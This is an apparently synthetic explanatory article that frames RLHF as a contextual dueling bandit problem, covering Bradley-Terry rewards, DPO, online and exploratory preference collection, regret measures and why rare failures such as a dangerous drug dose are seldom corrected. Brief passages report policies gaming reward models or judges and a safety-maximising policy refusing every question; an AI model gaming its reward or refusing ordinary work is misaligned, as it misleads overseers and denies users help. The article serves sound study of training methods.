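# Preference feedback on a model's own outputs as a dueling bandit problem, and what happens to failures that are rarely sampled or rarely noticed

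## How a model is trained on comparisons of its own responses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model using judgements of its responses. The model produces two responses to the same prompt, a rater picks the better one, and a training algorithm makes responses like the winner more likely. OpenAI used RLHF for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude and Meta for Llama 2, and it remains a common late step in building a chat model. It usually follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large collection of text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers.

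Developers collect comparisons because they cannot write down a formula for a good answer. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants humour, which is hard to score with an objective rule. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) notes that people also find it easier to choose between two responses than to give one an absolute score.

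The model learns what raters know through their comparisons of pairs of its responses. A fault that occurs once in ten thousand responses may never be shown to a rater, and a rater who is shown it may not notice it. Whether training still corrects the fault depends on how each step works.

### One round of the loop

Researchers treat the model as a policy π, which is a probability distribution over responses y for each prompt x. One round of training goes roughly as follows.

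1. Draw a prompt x from a pool of prompts.
2. Sample two responses, y₁ and y₂, from the current policy.
3. Ask a rater which is better, and store the prompt, both responses and the rater's label. This record is a comparison.
4. Update the policy on the comparisons stored so far, then start again.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic ran the loop. Crowdworkers wrote messages on any subject, picked the more helpful and honest of two responses to each, and then continued the conversation. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. In a separate task, the workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The interface also recorded how strong each preference was, but the researchers used this only to drop the weakest preferences and treated the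 rest alike.

Each comparison therefore records a single bit, which is the response the rater preferred. These labels are noisy, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of them. The label also omits the rater's reason, so a response rejected for a dangerous error gets the same label as one rejected for a clumsy opening. Many teams now use another language model as the rater instead of a person.

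### From labels to a reward

To learn from these bits, most methods assume that a hidden number, the reward r(x, y), lies behind the rater's choices. The Bradley-Terry model links the two:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose one response has reward 2 and the other has reward 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) ≈ 0.73, so the rater picks the better response about 73 times in 100. With a difference of 3, the rater picks the better response about 95 times in 100. If the rewards are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either response. Adding 5 to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can only provide information about differences in reward between responses to the same prompt.

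The assumption is crude but has some support. Bai and colleagues found that the scores of a model trained on helpfulness comparisons predicted raters' choices about as often as the formula implies. The fit was worse among high-scoring responses, where they had little data.

A reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers commonly start from the fine-tuned language model and add a layer that outputs a single score. With y_w for the winning response and y_l for the losing one, training minimises the average over all comparisons of

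−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If the reward model scores the winner 1 point higher, the loss on that pair is 0.31. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are tied and 1.31 if the loser is 1 point ahead. Minimising the sum of these losses gives the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. The sum includes only responses that somebody compared, so the reward model extrapolates to all others. Chaudhari and colleagues list wrong scores on unseen inputs among the main limitations of the approach.

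### From a reward to a new policy

Simply maximising the estimated reward goes wrong. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a policy which does nothing but maximise a safety reward tends to refuse every question. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, the model as it stood before preference training:

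maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second, the KL penalty, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over those responses, multiplied by the weight β. The penalty keeps the policy in the region covered by the reward model's training data and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

This objective has an exact solution:

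π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. If the reference policy produces two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 1, the best policy produces the better one 2.7 times as often as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.1.

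The same formula also implies that optimisation changes the odds between two responses only if their estimated rewards differ. If the reward model gives a faulty response the same score as a sound one, the odds between the two remain what they were under the reference policy, however long training runs.

Nobody can compute Z(x), because it sums over every possible text. The usual workaround is reinforcement learning, which samples responses from the current policy, scores each by its reward minus the penalty, and raises the probability of those that score well. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the best-known algorithm for this, and it has a reputation for being unstable and needing a lot of compute.

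### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to fit the same objective without a separate reward model. They solved the formula above for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Any policy thus implies a reward, namely β times the log of how much more likely it makes a response than the reference policy did. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and since Z(x) is the same for both responses, the term nobody could compute cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

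−log σ( β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

At the start π equals π_ref, so both terms are zero and the loss on every pair is 0.69. If training then doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the bracket at β = 0.1 is 0.1 × log 4 ≈ 0.14, which implies that the winner wins 53% of the time. Reaching the 73% in the earlier example would require shifting the odds between the two responses by a factor of 22,000, the same figure as before. Each gradient step raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, more strongly on pairs that the implied reward currently ranks in the wrong order.

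With no optimisation error, DPO and the two-stage route arrive at the same policy. DPO is much simpler to run because it needs no sampling during training, but this also limits it to comparisons that already exist.

### Offline, iterative and online collection

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides RLHF by where the comparisons come from. Offline preference learning uses a fixed set of comparisons collected beforehand, often of responses from the reference policy or other companies' models. Online preference learning keeps collecting comparisons of the current model's responses during training. In its pure form, it updates the policy after every pair. Because updating a large model takes a lot of compute, practitioners gather a large batch of comparisons between updates, and *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*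 (2024) uses the word "iterative" only for this approach. Strictly speaking, such methods are only partly online, as *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) acknowledges in a footnote.

The related term "on-policy" describes responses sampled from the current version of the model. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people who work with preference data use the term more loosely, for responses from the same family of models.

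The argument for collecting fresh comparisons is that training moves the model far from its starting point. Dong and colleagues cite training runs by Bai and colleagues in which the average ratio between a response's probability under the trained policy and under the initial one exceeded e²⁵, or roughly 70 billion. Comparisons of the initial model's responses provide little information about a model that has changed this much. About once a week, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare responses from the newly trained model, then retrained on the enlarged dataset.

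They also ran a controlled test with two models. One trained on about 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's responses. The other trained on the same number of comparisons, but only a third used the initial model's responses. Another third used responses that an early reward model ranked best among several samples (usually 16), and the rest used responses from the weekly models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. Because its data added both reward-model selection and the weekly models, the test is stronger evidence for using newer and better-chosen responses in general than for online collection in particular.

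Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, gave offline and iterative DPO the same initial comparisons. In the iterative version, a reward model fitted to those comparisons labelled all the new responses. Iterative DPO still performed better at both model sizes they tested. They attribute part of the advantage to the separate reward model, which was more accurate on new responses than the reward implied by a DPO policy. An offline method that used the reward model's probabilities did about as well as iterative DPO in roughly 42% less training time.

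That paper mentions in passing that relabelling with a learned model cannot add information to the original comparisons. This is its more important point for rare faults, because if no rater ever judged a certain fault, the reward model's later labels for it are guesses.

*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, reports a contrary result. On Danish tasks, offline DPO gained about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline. The paper attributes the weaker online result to the policy learning to exploit the biases of an external reward model that scored its responses during training. The study tested only one 9-billion-parameter model on one language's tasks, but the mechanism is familiar.

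Still, practice has on balance moved towards repeated collection. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production RLHF as an ongoing process in which teams revise the preference data and the reward models. Lambert describes how a vendor might deliver human comparisons in weekly batches over a six-week contract, with the buyer hoping to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth batch. The leading laboratories have not disclosed how they mix human and machine labels.

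Two technical reports from 2026 give more detail.

- Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, set out a recipe from Amazon in which RLHF is the last of eight stages. They put it last because its reward, an automated judge's opinion of open-ended answers, is the one a policy can most easily game. The whole recipe uses no new human annotation, so "human feedback" survives here mainly in the name.
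- *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), on a model from NVIDIA, describes strictly on-policy training: sample a group of responses from the current policy, score them, take one gradient step, and sample again. It also drops the KL penalty. With β at zero the exact solution above no longer applies, and presumably only the limited length of training keeps the policy near its starting point.

Online collection helps correct only the faults that a model produces while the data is being collected. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Large Language Model Post-Training* that on-policy training exposes failures that arise only when the model runs on its own output, and that a fixed dataset may contain few of these. They add that online preference optimization is still limited to what the model generates. They are concerned with good behaviour that the model seldom shows, but the limit applies equally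 to bad behaviour. Bai and colleagues also worried that RLHF narrows the range of a model's responses and therefore the variety of the next batch, so they collected ratings on several versions of the model at once.

### Bandits and the running example

In a bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", a player faces a row of machines whose average payouts are unknown. Each round she picks one and sees what it pays, but not what the others would have paid. She must therefore divide her plays between the machine that has done best so far and machines she hardly knows, and she learns nothing about a machine she never tries, however good or bad it is. In a contextual bandit, she also gets some information before each choice. Xiong and colleagues cast RLHF in this form, with the prompt as the context and every possible response as a machine. When the feedback is a comparison,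 the problem becomes a dueling bandit, in which the player picks two machines and sees only which one won.

For example, a developer might collect N = 50,000 comparisons. This is a realistic number, since Bai and colleagues' separate helpfulness collections held between 22,000 and 52,000 comparisons, and their largest harmlessness collection held 42,000. The model has a serious fault, such as giving a dangerous drug dose in an otherwise good medical answer, that appears in 1 of every 10,000 responses, so the failure rate p is 0.0001. After release, the model writes 10 million responses a day. If training has not lowered p, about 1,000 responses a day contain the fault.

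Whether training lowers p depends on whether the fault ever appeared in a pair that a rater compared and, if it did, whether the rater noticed it. The chance that it appeared depends on p, N and how the developer chose the pairs. The chance that a rater notices a fault that is present is the notice rate d, which can be low even for simple faults. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and report that the workers often preferred responses with broken web links.

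## Stating the loop as a contextual dueling bandit

The simplest dueling bandit has K options and a table of win probabilities. The entry P(a, b) is the chance that option a beats option b in one comparison. P(a, b) and P(b, a) add up to 1, and an option paired with itself wins half the time. The learner doesn't know the table at the start, and each comparison gives it one noisy bit about a single entry.

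The standard case in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) is a search engine newly installed on a company's internal network, with K built-in methods of ranking results. Users can't easily score a ranking on an absolute scale, but their clicks can show which of two rankings they prefer. The engine interleaves the results of both rankings in one list and records which results people click. Each poor ranking wastes a user's time, so the engine has to find the best method without using the others too often.

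Yue and colleagues assume that the options have a fixed order from best to worst and that the win probabilities are consistent with it. If a is better than b and b is better than c, then a must beat c at least as often as a beats b, and at least as often as b beats c. The Bradley-Terry model meets this condition. Their algorithm compares options until it is confident of the best one, then keeps pairing that option with itself. Neither choice in such a pair falls short of the best, but comparing them provides no new information.

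### From search rankings to prompts and responses

*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) lets the win probabilities depend on a context, such as information about the user or the query in web search. No single option is best in every context, so the learner now needs a good policy.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) applies this setting to RLHF. The prompt is again the context, the responses are the options, the rater's label is the outcome of the duel, and the language model is the policy.

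A table with an entry for every pair of responses would be far too large to learn. *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits* (Saha, 2021) therefore describes each option by d numbers, its features, and assumes that its score is a weighted sum of them. The learner doesn't know the weights. Win probabilities depend on the scores through the Bradley-Terry model, so each comparison provides information about the weights and hence about every option, including those nobody has compared.

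This version is close to a real reward model. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, point out that the features could come from a pretrained language model with its last layer removed. The unknown weights are then those of a new last layer. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) drops the weighted sum and allows the reward to be a non-linear function of the features.

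### Three meanings of "best"

If every response has a reward, the best response is the one with the highest reward. A table of win probabilities allows several definitions.

- A Condorcet winner beats every other option more than half the time.
- A Borda winner has the highest chance of beating an opponent picked uniformly at random.
- A von Neumann winner is a lottery over options that wins at least half the time against every option.

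Under the Bradley-Terry model, all three pick out the response with the highest reward. Without that assumption, they can differ, and a Condorcet winner may not exist.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. Every response loses to another one, so there is no Condorcet winner, and all three tie on the Borda criterion. A policy that produces A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c wins with probability 0.5 + 0.1(c − b) against A, 0.5 + 0.1(a − c) against B and 0.5 + 0.1(b − a) against C. The von Neumann winner must win at least half the time against each response, which requires c ≥ b, a ≥ c and b ≥ a, so it produces each response a third of the time.

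Such cycles can arise even if every rater is consistent. Suppose a third of the raters rank the responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of the raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If four labels in ten are coin flips, each win rate drops to 60%.

A reward model fitted to equal numbers of these comparisons would give all three responses the same reward, and training would keep their relative probabilities the same as in the reference policy. If the reference policy produced A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, a policy that always answered C would beat it 57% of the time.

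In a different table, A beats both B and C 51% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner and therefore the von Neumann winner. But against an opponent picked at random from the other two, A wins 51% of the time and B wins 69.5%, so B is the Borda winner. No set of rewards can produce this table under Bradley-Terry, because a response that beats B 51% of the time would have to beat C about 90% of the time. Das and colleagues remark that a Condorcet winner is always also the Borda winner, which is true under the Bradley-Terry model they use but not for this table.

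A reward model trained on equal numbers of the three comparisons would also put B first, because fitting a Bradley-Terry model makes each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. But B's lead depends on how often it is compared with C. If the other opponents are split evenly between A and B, B leads only when C makes up more than 2.5% of opponents, so A leads if C is a failure that appears in one response in 10,000.

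Dudík and colleagues object to the Borda winner for a related reason. Adding identical copies of an option can change which option wins. With 50 paraphrases of A, 50 of B and a single C, C is about 1% of the opponents and A becomes the Borda winner. Language models produce paraphrases all the time. The von Neumann winner always exists, and copies do not affect it in this way.

To find out how often Condorcet winners exist, they drew sets of search rankings at random from a collection of 136 and simulated users' clicks. The share of sets with a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the sets grew. Even so, among more than a million sampled tables, no von Neumann winner needed a lottery over more than five rankings, and most needed one or three. Simulated searchers choosing between rankings are weak evidence about language models, but there is no obvious reason why a much larger set of responses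 should be more likely to have a Condorcet winner.

Dudík and colleagues extend the definitions to whole policies by treating each policy as one option. The chance that policy π beats policy ρ is then the average, over prompts, of the chance that π's response beats ρ's. A policy can therefore be unbeaten while losing badly on a few rare prompts, if every available alternative loses more to it on the other prompts.

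### Ways of measuring regret

Regret compares the learner's choices with the best available ones, but researchers disagree about which choices to count. Suppose the best possible response to a prompt has reward 3, and the learner shows a rater two responses with rewards 2 and 0. These fall short of the best response by 1 and 3.

| Regret measure | What it counts | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses | Average shortfall of the pair | 2 |
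| Better response only | Smaller of the two shortfalls | 1 |
| First response only | Shortfall of y₁ | 1 or 3, depending on the order |
| KL-regularised | Shortfall of the whole policy in reward minus KL penalty | Not determined by one pair |
| Worst prompt | Final policy's shortfall on its worst prompt | Nothing, unless the final policy still falls short |

Every measure except the last sums its shortfalls over the rounds of training. Yue and colleagues define the first two and call them strong and weak regret. Users of their search engine see results from both rankings, so it makes sense to count the shortfalls of both. Under weak regret, the learner can pair a good option with an experimental one without the experimental one adding any regret.

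They measure the shortfall in win probability, as the amount by which the best option's chance of beating the chosen one exceeds 50%. Saha measures it in reward and shows that the two scales agree up to a constant factor, but only because she restricts scores to between 0 and 1. Without that restriction, they can differ greatly for serious failures. A response 5 points below the best has a win-probability shortfall of 0.49, and one 50 points below has a shortfall of 0.50, so a fatal error counts about the same as an ordinary bad answer on that scale.

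Ji and colleagues count only the first response. They argue that users pick the response they like best, so only that response matters. This seems a better argument for weak regret, since the user may not pick the first response. The difference may be small in their theoretical algorithm, because it picks the second response uniformly at random and chooses the first to look as good as possible against it.

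KL-regularised regret uses the KL-penalised training objective from the previous section. Writing J(π) for that objective and π* for the policy that maximises it, substituting the exact solution for the reward gives

J(π*) − J(π) = β · KL(π ‖ π*)

averaged over prompts. The shortfall is zero only when the learner's policy is exactly π*. This is not the same as never failing, because even π* keeps the reference policy's odds between a sound response and a faulty one that raters score equally.

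Das and colleagues judge only the policy that comes out at the end:

R(T) = max over prompts x of [ max over responses y of r(x, y) − r(x, π_T(x)) ]

Here π_T is the policy after T comparisons, and it gives one fixed response to each prompt. A prompt that users type once a year counts as much as one they type every minute, so this measure is much stricter about failures tied to unusual prompts than an average over prompts would be. It is no stricter about failures that appear at random among the responses to a prompt. A language model samples its responses, so the natural extension is to average the reward over them. A fault that lowers the reward by 10 points and appears in one of every 10,000 responses to a prompt then adds only 0.001 to the shortfall on that prompt.

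### Turning comparisons into rewards

Saha explains why an ordinary bandit algorithm fails here if it treats each pair of responses as a single option and receives a reward of 1 whenever the first response wins. The algorithm would settle on the pair whose first response wins most often, which is the best response against the worst. Low regret instead requires it to end up playing the best response on both sides, where the first response wins only half the time.

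A workable alternative is to run two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm against each other. Each copy picks one option, and a win for one is a loss for the other. As each copy adjusts its choices to win more often, the pair approaches a von Neumann winner. Dudík and colleagues credit this "sparring" idea to *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (2014) and extend it to the contextual setting.

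In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) take a different approach when preferences do come from a hidden reward. They place an interface between the raters and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which needs a reward for each response it produces.

1. Keep a set of all reward functions that fit the labels so far.
2. When the algorithm asks for the reward of a response, check whether the functions in the set roughly agree on how far it lies above or below a fixed baseline response. If they do, return that value without asking a rater.
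3. If they disagree, have raters compare the response with the baseline many times, and convert the win rate into a reward difference. Under Bradley-Terry, 73 wins in 100 means that the response is about 1 point better.
4. Remove the reward functions that no longer fit, and continue.

The algorithm needs raters only while the reward is uncertain, so the number of labels depends on how complicated the reward is, not on how many responses it samples. Wang and colleagues conclude that, for a wide range of problems, learning from preferences is not much harder than learning from rewards.

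Their result depends on knowing the function that links reward differences to win rates. If a 73% win rate could mean a reward difference of either 1 or 3, it can be impossible to identify the best policy, even with only two candidate functions. The function must also have some slope everywhere. Wang and colleagues show that a rater who always picks the better response can be less useful than a noisy one, because perfect labels show which response is better but not by how much. A learner needs the size of the difference whenever it has to weigh a small chance of a terrible outcome against a likely improvement.

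Real raters come close to this problem for severe failures. Under Bradley-Terry, the win rate changes by about 20 percentage points per point of reward when two responses differ in reward by 1 point, but by less than 0.01 percentage points when they differ by 10. Once raters reject a dangerous answer nearly every time, more labels add very little information about how dangerous it is.

Wang and colleagues also require both responses in a comparison to come from the learner, since people may struggle to judge artificial ones. Their method therefore shares the limit of online collection noted earlier.

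### Preferences without a reward

Some researchers do not assume a hidden reward. Wang and colleagues cite Tversky's 1969 experiments, in which people's choices formed cycles, and for such cases they look for a von Neumann winner. They treat the problem as a game between two policies, where each policy's payoff is its chance of producing the preferred response. A policy that is a best reply to itself is a von Neumann winner, and established methods for solving games can find one.

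Since 2024, several groups have applied this approach to language models, usually under the name Nash learning. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, review this work and analyse a model that allows cycles but still has a manageable number of parameters:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( φ(x, y₁)ᵀ Θ φ(x, y₂) )

φ(x, y) is the list of features of a response, and Θ is an unknown square matrix that changes sign when its rows and columns are swapped. Exchanging the two responses therefore turns a win rate of 60% into 40%, as it should. The logistic function σ is one of several link functions that the model permits.

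With two features per response, the model can reproduce the cycle of A, B and C. The features can place each response on a circle, with the number inside σ equal to 0.47 times the sine of the angle from the first response to the second. If A, B and C are evenly spaced, each step round the circle is 120 degrees, so the number is about 0.41 and each response beats the next 60% of the time. A single reward per response can't reproduce the cycle because it places responses on a line.

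Without rewards, regret needs a new definition. Lee and colleagues measure how far a policy's chance of winning against its strongest opponent falls below one half, after applying a penalty with weight β to both policies. KL divergence from the reference policy is one possible penalty, but they show that fast learning does not require it. Only one of the two policies counts towards the regret, because the developer will deploy only one. Saha and Krishnamurthy (2022), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits Under Realizability*, had earlier introduced a "best response regret" for dueling bandits, which they describe as strictly stronger than previous measures.

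General preference models describe raters more accurately, but they don't represent how bad a failure is. Suppose model X writes a little better than model Y, so raters prefer its responses 55% of the time, but one in 10,000 of X's responses contains a lethal dose. Even if raters catch every lethal response, X still beats Y about 55% of the time and is the winner by all three definitions.

A reward can in principle reverse this result. The better style adds 0.2 points, so Y has the higher average reward if a lethal response loses more than 2,000 points. However, raters would reject a response practically every time whether it was 20 or 2,000 points worse. Comparisons can't distinguish the two, so the developer would have to get the severity of the failure from another source.

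### What the mapping leaves out

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. To handle a set this large, bandit theory assumes that the reward depends on a limited set of features. If those features are almost the same for 5 mg and 50 mg, the learner will assign almost the same reward to the safe and the dangerous dose, regardless of which one raters prefer.

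The standard bandit learner also updates after every round instead of in batches. Wang and colleagues point out that waiting for a human at each step would disrupt training, and they design their interface to need only a limited number of batches. A failure that raters spot early in a batch can't affect which responses they see later in that batch.

Raters also disagree, and the table of win probabilities doesn't show how. A win rate of 60% may mean that every rater leans slightly towards one response, or that a fifth of them always prefer it and the others choose at random. If that fifth are doctors and the question is medical, a developer would want to treat the two cases differently. Yue and colleagues also assume that win probabilities stay fixed over time, which may not hold if a developer changes the instructions or hires different raters.

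The prompts can change too. Dudík and colleagues mostly assume that every prompt comes from the same distribution, but people may use a released model for purposes that its training didn't cover. The worst-prompt measure of Das and colleagues protects against changes in how often known prompts appear, but not against prompts outside the set.

Finally, most regret measures count bad responses during training against the learner, but the developer cares mainly about the policy it will release. A search engine has live users from the first day, so it should stop showing poor rankings quickly. Yue and colleagues' algorithms do this by comparing a few strong options many times and the rest only a few times each. In RLHF, a dangerous dose shown to a paid rater harms no patient, and the label may be the only chance to correct the fault before release. Dudík and colleagues also describe a setting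 that fits RLHF better, in which the learner explores freely for a fixed number of rounds and is judged only on the policy it produces at the end.

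## Choosing which prompts and responses to compare

For each comparison, a developer chooses a prompt and two responses. The usual method is passive sampling, where the developer compares whatever the current policy produces. The alternative is deliberate exploration, where the developer chooses prompts or responses because their reward is uncertain. The method affects how often a rare fault reaches a rater.

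### Two draws from the current policy

Online DPO is the standard form of passive sampling. It repeats three steps.

1. Fit the policy to all comparisons collected so far, using the DPO loss.
2. Draw a prompt and sample two responses to it from that policy.
3. Have a rater label the pair, and add it to the collection.

The method is simple, needs no estimate of uncertainty, and keeps the comparisons up to date as the model changes. But it doesn't steer the model towards unfamiliar responses. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that the method can miss a much better response if the reference policy seldom produces it. Similarly, as training makes a fault rarer, fewer pairs contain it, so the corrective signal weakens before the fault is gone.

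### One draw from the current policy and one from the reference

Xie and colleagues propose exploratory preference optimization (XPO), which changes the source of the second response and the training loss in online DPO.

1. Draw a prompt x. Sample y from the current policy and y′ from the reference policy.
2. Have a rater label the pair, and add it to the collection.
3. Choose the next policy to minimise

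   (DPO loss on all comparisons so far) + α · Σ log π(y′ | x)

   where the sum runs over all the reference responses sampled so far.
4. Repeat, and at the end keep whichever policy scores best on the KL-penalised objective.

The added term is the exploration bonus, and α sets its strength. Minimising this term lowers the probability of responses the reference policy has already produced, which leaves more probability for others.

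The formula behind DPO shows why this is a form of optimism. In it, the reward of y′ equals β log(π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)) + β log Z(x), where β log Z(x) is the highest value of the KL-penalised objective that any policy can reach on that prompt. If the reward of y′ stays fixed and the policy makes y′ less likely, β log Z(x) has to rise. With β = 1, halving the probability of y′ raises it by 0.69. The policy then behaves as if better responses existed elsewhere. It gains reward if they do exist; otherwise, raters reject what it tries, and the new labels correct the estimate.

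Xie and colleagues draw the second response from the reference policy because drawing both from the current policy can stop the algorithm from exploring when β is small. Their analysis also allows other choices, such as a randomly chosen earlier policy. Feng and Fu (2025) use a similar pairing in a purely theoretical analysis, *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*. Thompson sampling draws one candidate model at random, favouring those that fit the data, and acts as if it were correct. Feng and Fu compare the resulting policy with an older one.

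XPO has an advantage for rare faults because half of its responses come from a fixed reference policy, which keeps producing the original model's faults at their original rate. The exploration bonus helps less because it encourages the policy to look for responses that might be better than the known ones, without directing probability towards any particular kind of unfamiliar response.

The experimental evidence for XPO is thin. After three rounds of training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, XPO scored 29.4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, while iterative DPO scored 27.3 and 24.9. Xie and colleagues warn that changing only the random seed can shift such results by 3 to 4 points, which is more than either gap. They also describe drawing both responses in each pair from the current policy, so the experiment apparently tested the bonus but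 not the pairing of current responses with reference ones.

### Saturated labels

Pairing a strong response with a weak one has a cost, which comes from the shape of σ. Its slope at a reward gap of z is

σ′(z) = σ(z) · (1 − σ(z))

Each label gives more information about the gap when the slope σ′(z) is larger. Estimating the gap with a standard error of half a point takes roughly 4 / σ′(z) labels.

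| Reward gap | Better response wins | Slope of σ | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 38 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 226 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | about 12,000 |

At a gap of 8, the worse response wins about once in 3,000 comparisons. Even 12,000 labels would include only about four upsets, and the estimate of the gap would depend on them. Researchers call this flattening "saturation". As the previous section noted, it is why labels show that a severe failure loses but give little information about how bad it is.

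Whether this matters depends on β. Suppose raters do catch the dangerous dose in the running example, and a sound answer is 8 points better, but the reward model estimates the difference as 4. The exact solution then multiplies the odds of the fault by e^(−4/β) instead of e^(−8/β). At β = 1, the 1,000 faulty responses a day fall to about 18 a day, whereas a correct estimate would reduce them to about one every three days. At β = 0.1, both estimates practically eliminate the fault.

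A developer who needs to know how severe the failure is could compare it with a slightly better response, then compare that response with a slightly better one, and so on. Splitting a gap of 8 into four steps of 2 gives the same accuracy with about 600 labels instead of 12,000. This requires suitable intermediate responses, and the Bradley-Terry model must hold at every step.

### Updating the second sampler

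Saturation also hides differences between good responses. Suppose the reference policy's response has reward 0, and the current policy can produce responses with rewards 6 and 8. Both beat the reference response more than 99.7% of the time, so labels from those comparisons provide little information about which is better. In a direct comparison, the response with reward 8 would win 88% of the time.

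Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that comparing the current policy's responses with the reference policy's stops being useful once the current policy is clearly better. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, instead uses a comparison policy that improves in stages.

1. Use the reference policy as the first opponent.
2. Train a policy over T rounds. In each round, draw a prompt, sample one response from the current policy and one from the opponent, have a rater label them, and refit the policy using the DPO loss and an exploration bonus.
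3. Form the next opponent by picking at random among the policies from those T rounds.
4. Start training again from the reference policy, but against the new opponent. Use about as many stages as there are points in the reward range R, and return the result of the last stage.

Even a weak opponent is enough to find a policy about a point better. Once that policy becomes the opponent, the gap is small again and the labels are informative. If the best response is R points above the reference, about R stages should be enough to reach it.

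SE-POPO's bonus favours policies that may have a high chance of beating the opponent, whereas XPO's favours a high implied reward. Computing SE-POPO's full bonus requires sampling new responses during optimisation. Chen and colleagues found this too slow, so they used a simpler version that, like XPO's, lowers the probability of the opponent's responses.

In theory, the improvement is large. XPO's bound on the number of labels grows as e^(4R), while SE-POPO's grows as R⁷. At R = 8, these factors are about 80 trillion and 2 million. Both bounds contain other factors, so these figures don't predict how many labels a developer would need.

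The measured improvement is small. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a reward model as the rater. On held-out prompts, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3%, XPO 73.0% and iterative DPO 72.4%. Their AlpacaEval 2 scores were 40.1, 38.2 and 36.1, in the same order. Most of these differences are smaller than the variation between seeds that Xie and colleagues reported, although Chen and colleagues call the margin large. XPO and SE-POPO also produced responses about 4% longer than DPO's. Chen and colleagues attribute the extra length to the bonus, so the bonus probably shifts some probability to longer answers rather than to new ideas.

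They also tested the choice of opponent separately, using iterative DPO. After the second round, win rates were about 87% whether both responses came from the current policy or one came from the reference. After the third, they were 91.2% with two current responses and 89.4% with one from the reference, as saturation would predict. The average rewards in the same table favor using the reference in the third round, but this contradicts both the text and the main results, so those two entries are probably swapped.

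An improving opponent makes it easier to learn fine distinctions between good answers, but it doesn't help much with severe failures. A dangerous dose is still far worse than either policy's normal response, so its severity remains hard to estimate. SE-POPO also lacks XPO's steady supply of examples of the original model's faults.

### Keeping both responses near the best

*Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) explains why the second response matters even if the developer cares only about the first. The reward gap between two responses can't exceed their combined shortfall from the best response. If both are close to the best, the gap is close to zero and the slope of σ is close to its maximum of 0.25. If only one is close, the gap can still be large enough to saturate the label. Minimizing weak regret, which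 counts only the better response, therefore doesn't prevent saturation.

Their algorithm chooses the two responses by different rules.

1. Fit a reward function r₁ to the labels so far, and choose the response a that it scores highest.
2. Keep every reward function r that fits the labels nearly as well as r₁.
3. Choose the second response b, together with one of these functions r, to maximise

   r₁(b) + 2 · [(r₁(a) − r₁(b)) − (r(a) − r(b))]
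4. Have a rater compare a with b, and repeat.

The first term favours a second response that already looks good, and the part in brackets favours one that might do better against *a* than r₁ predicts.

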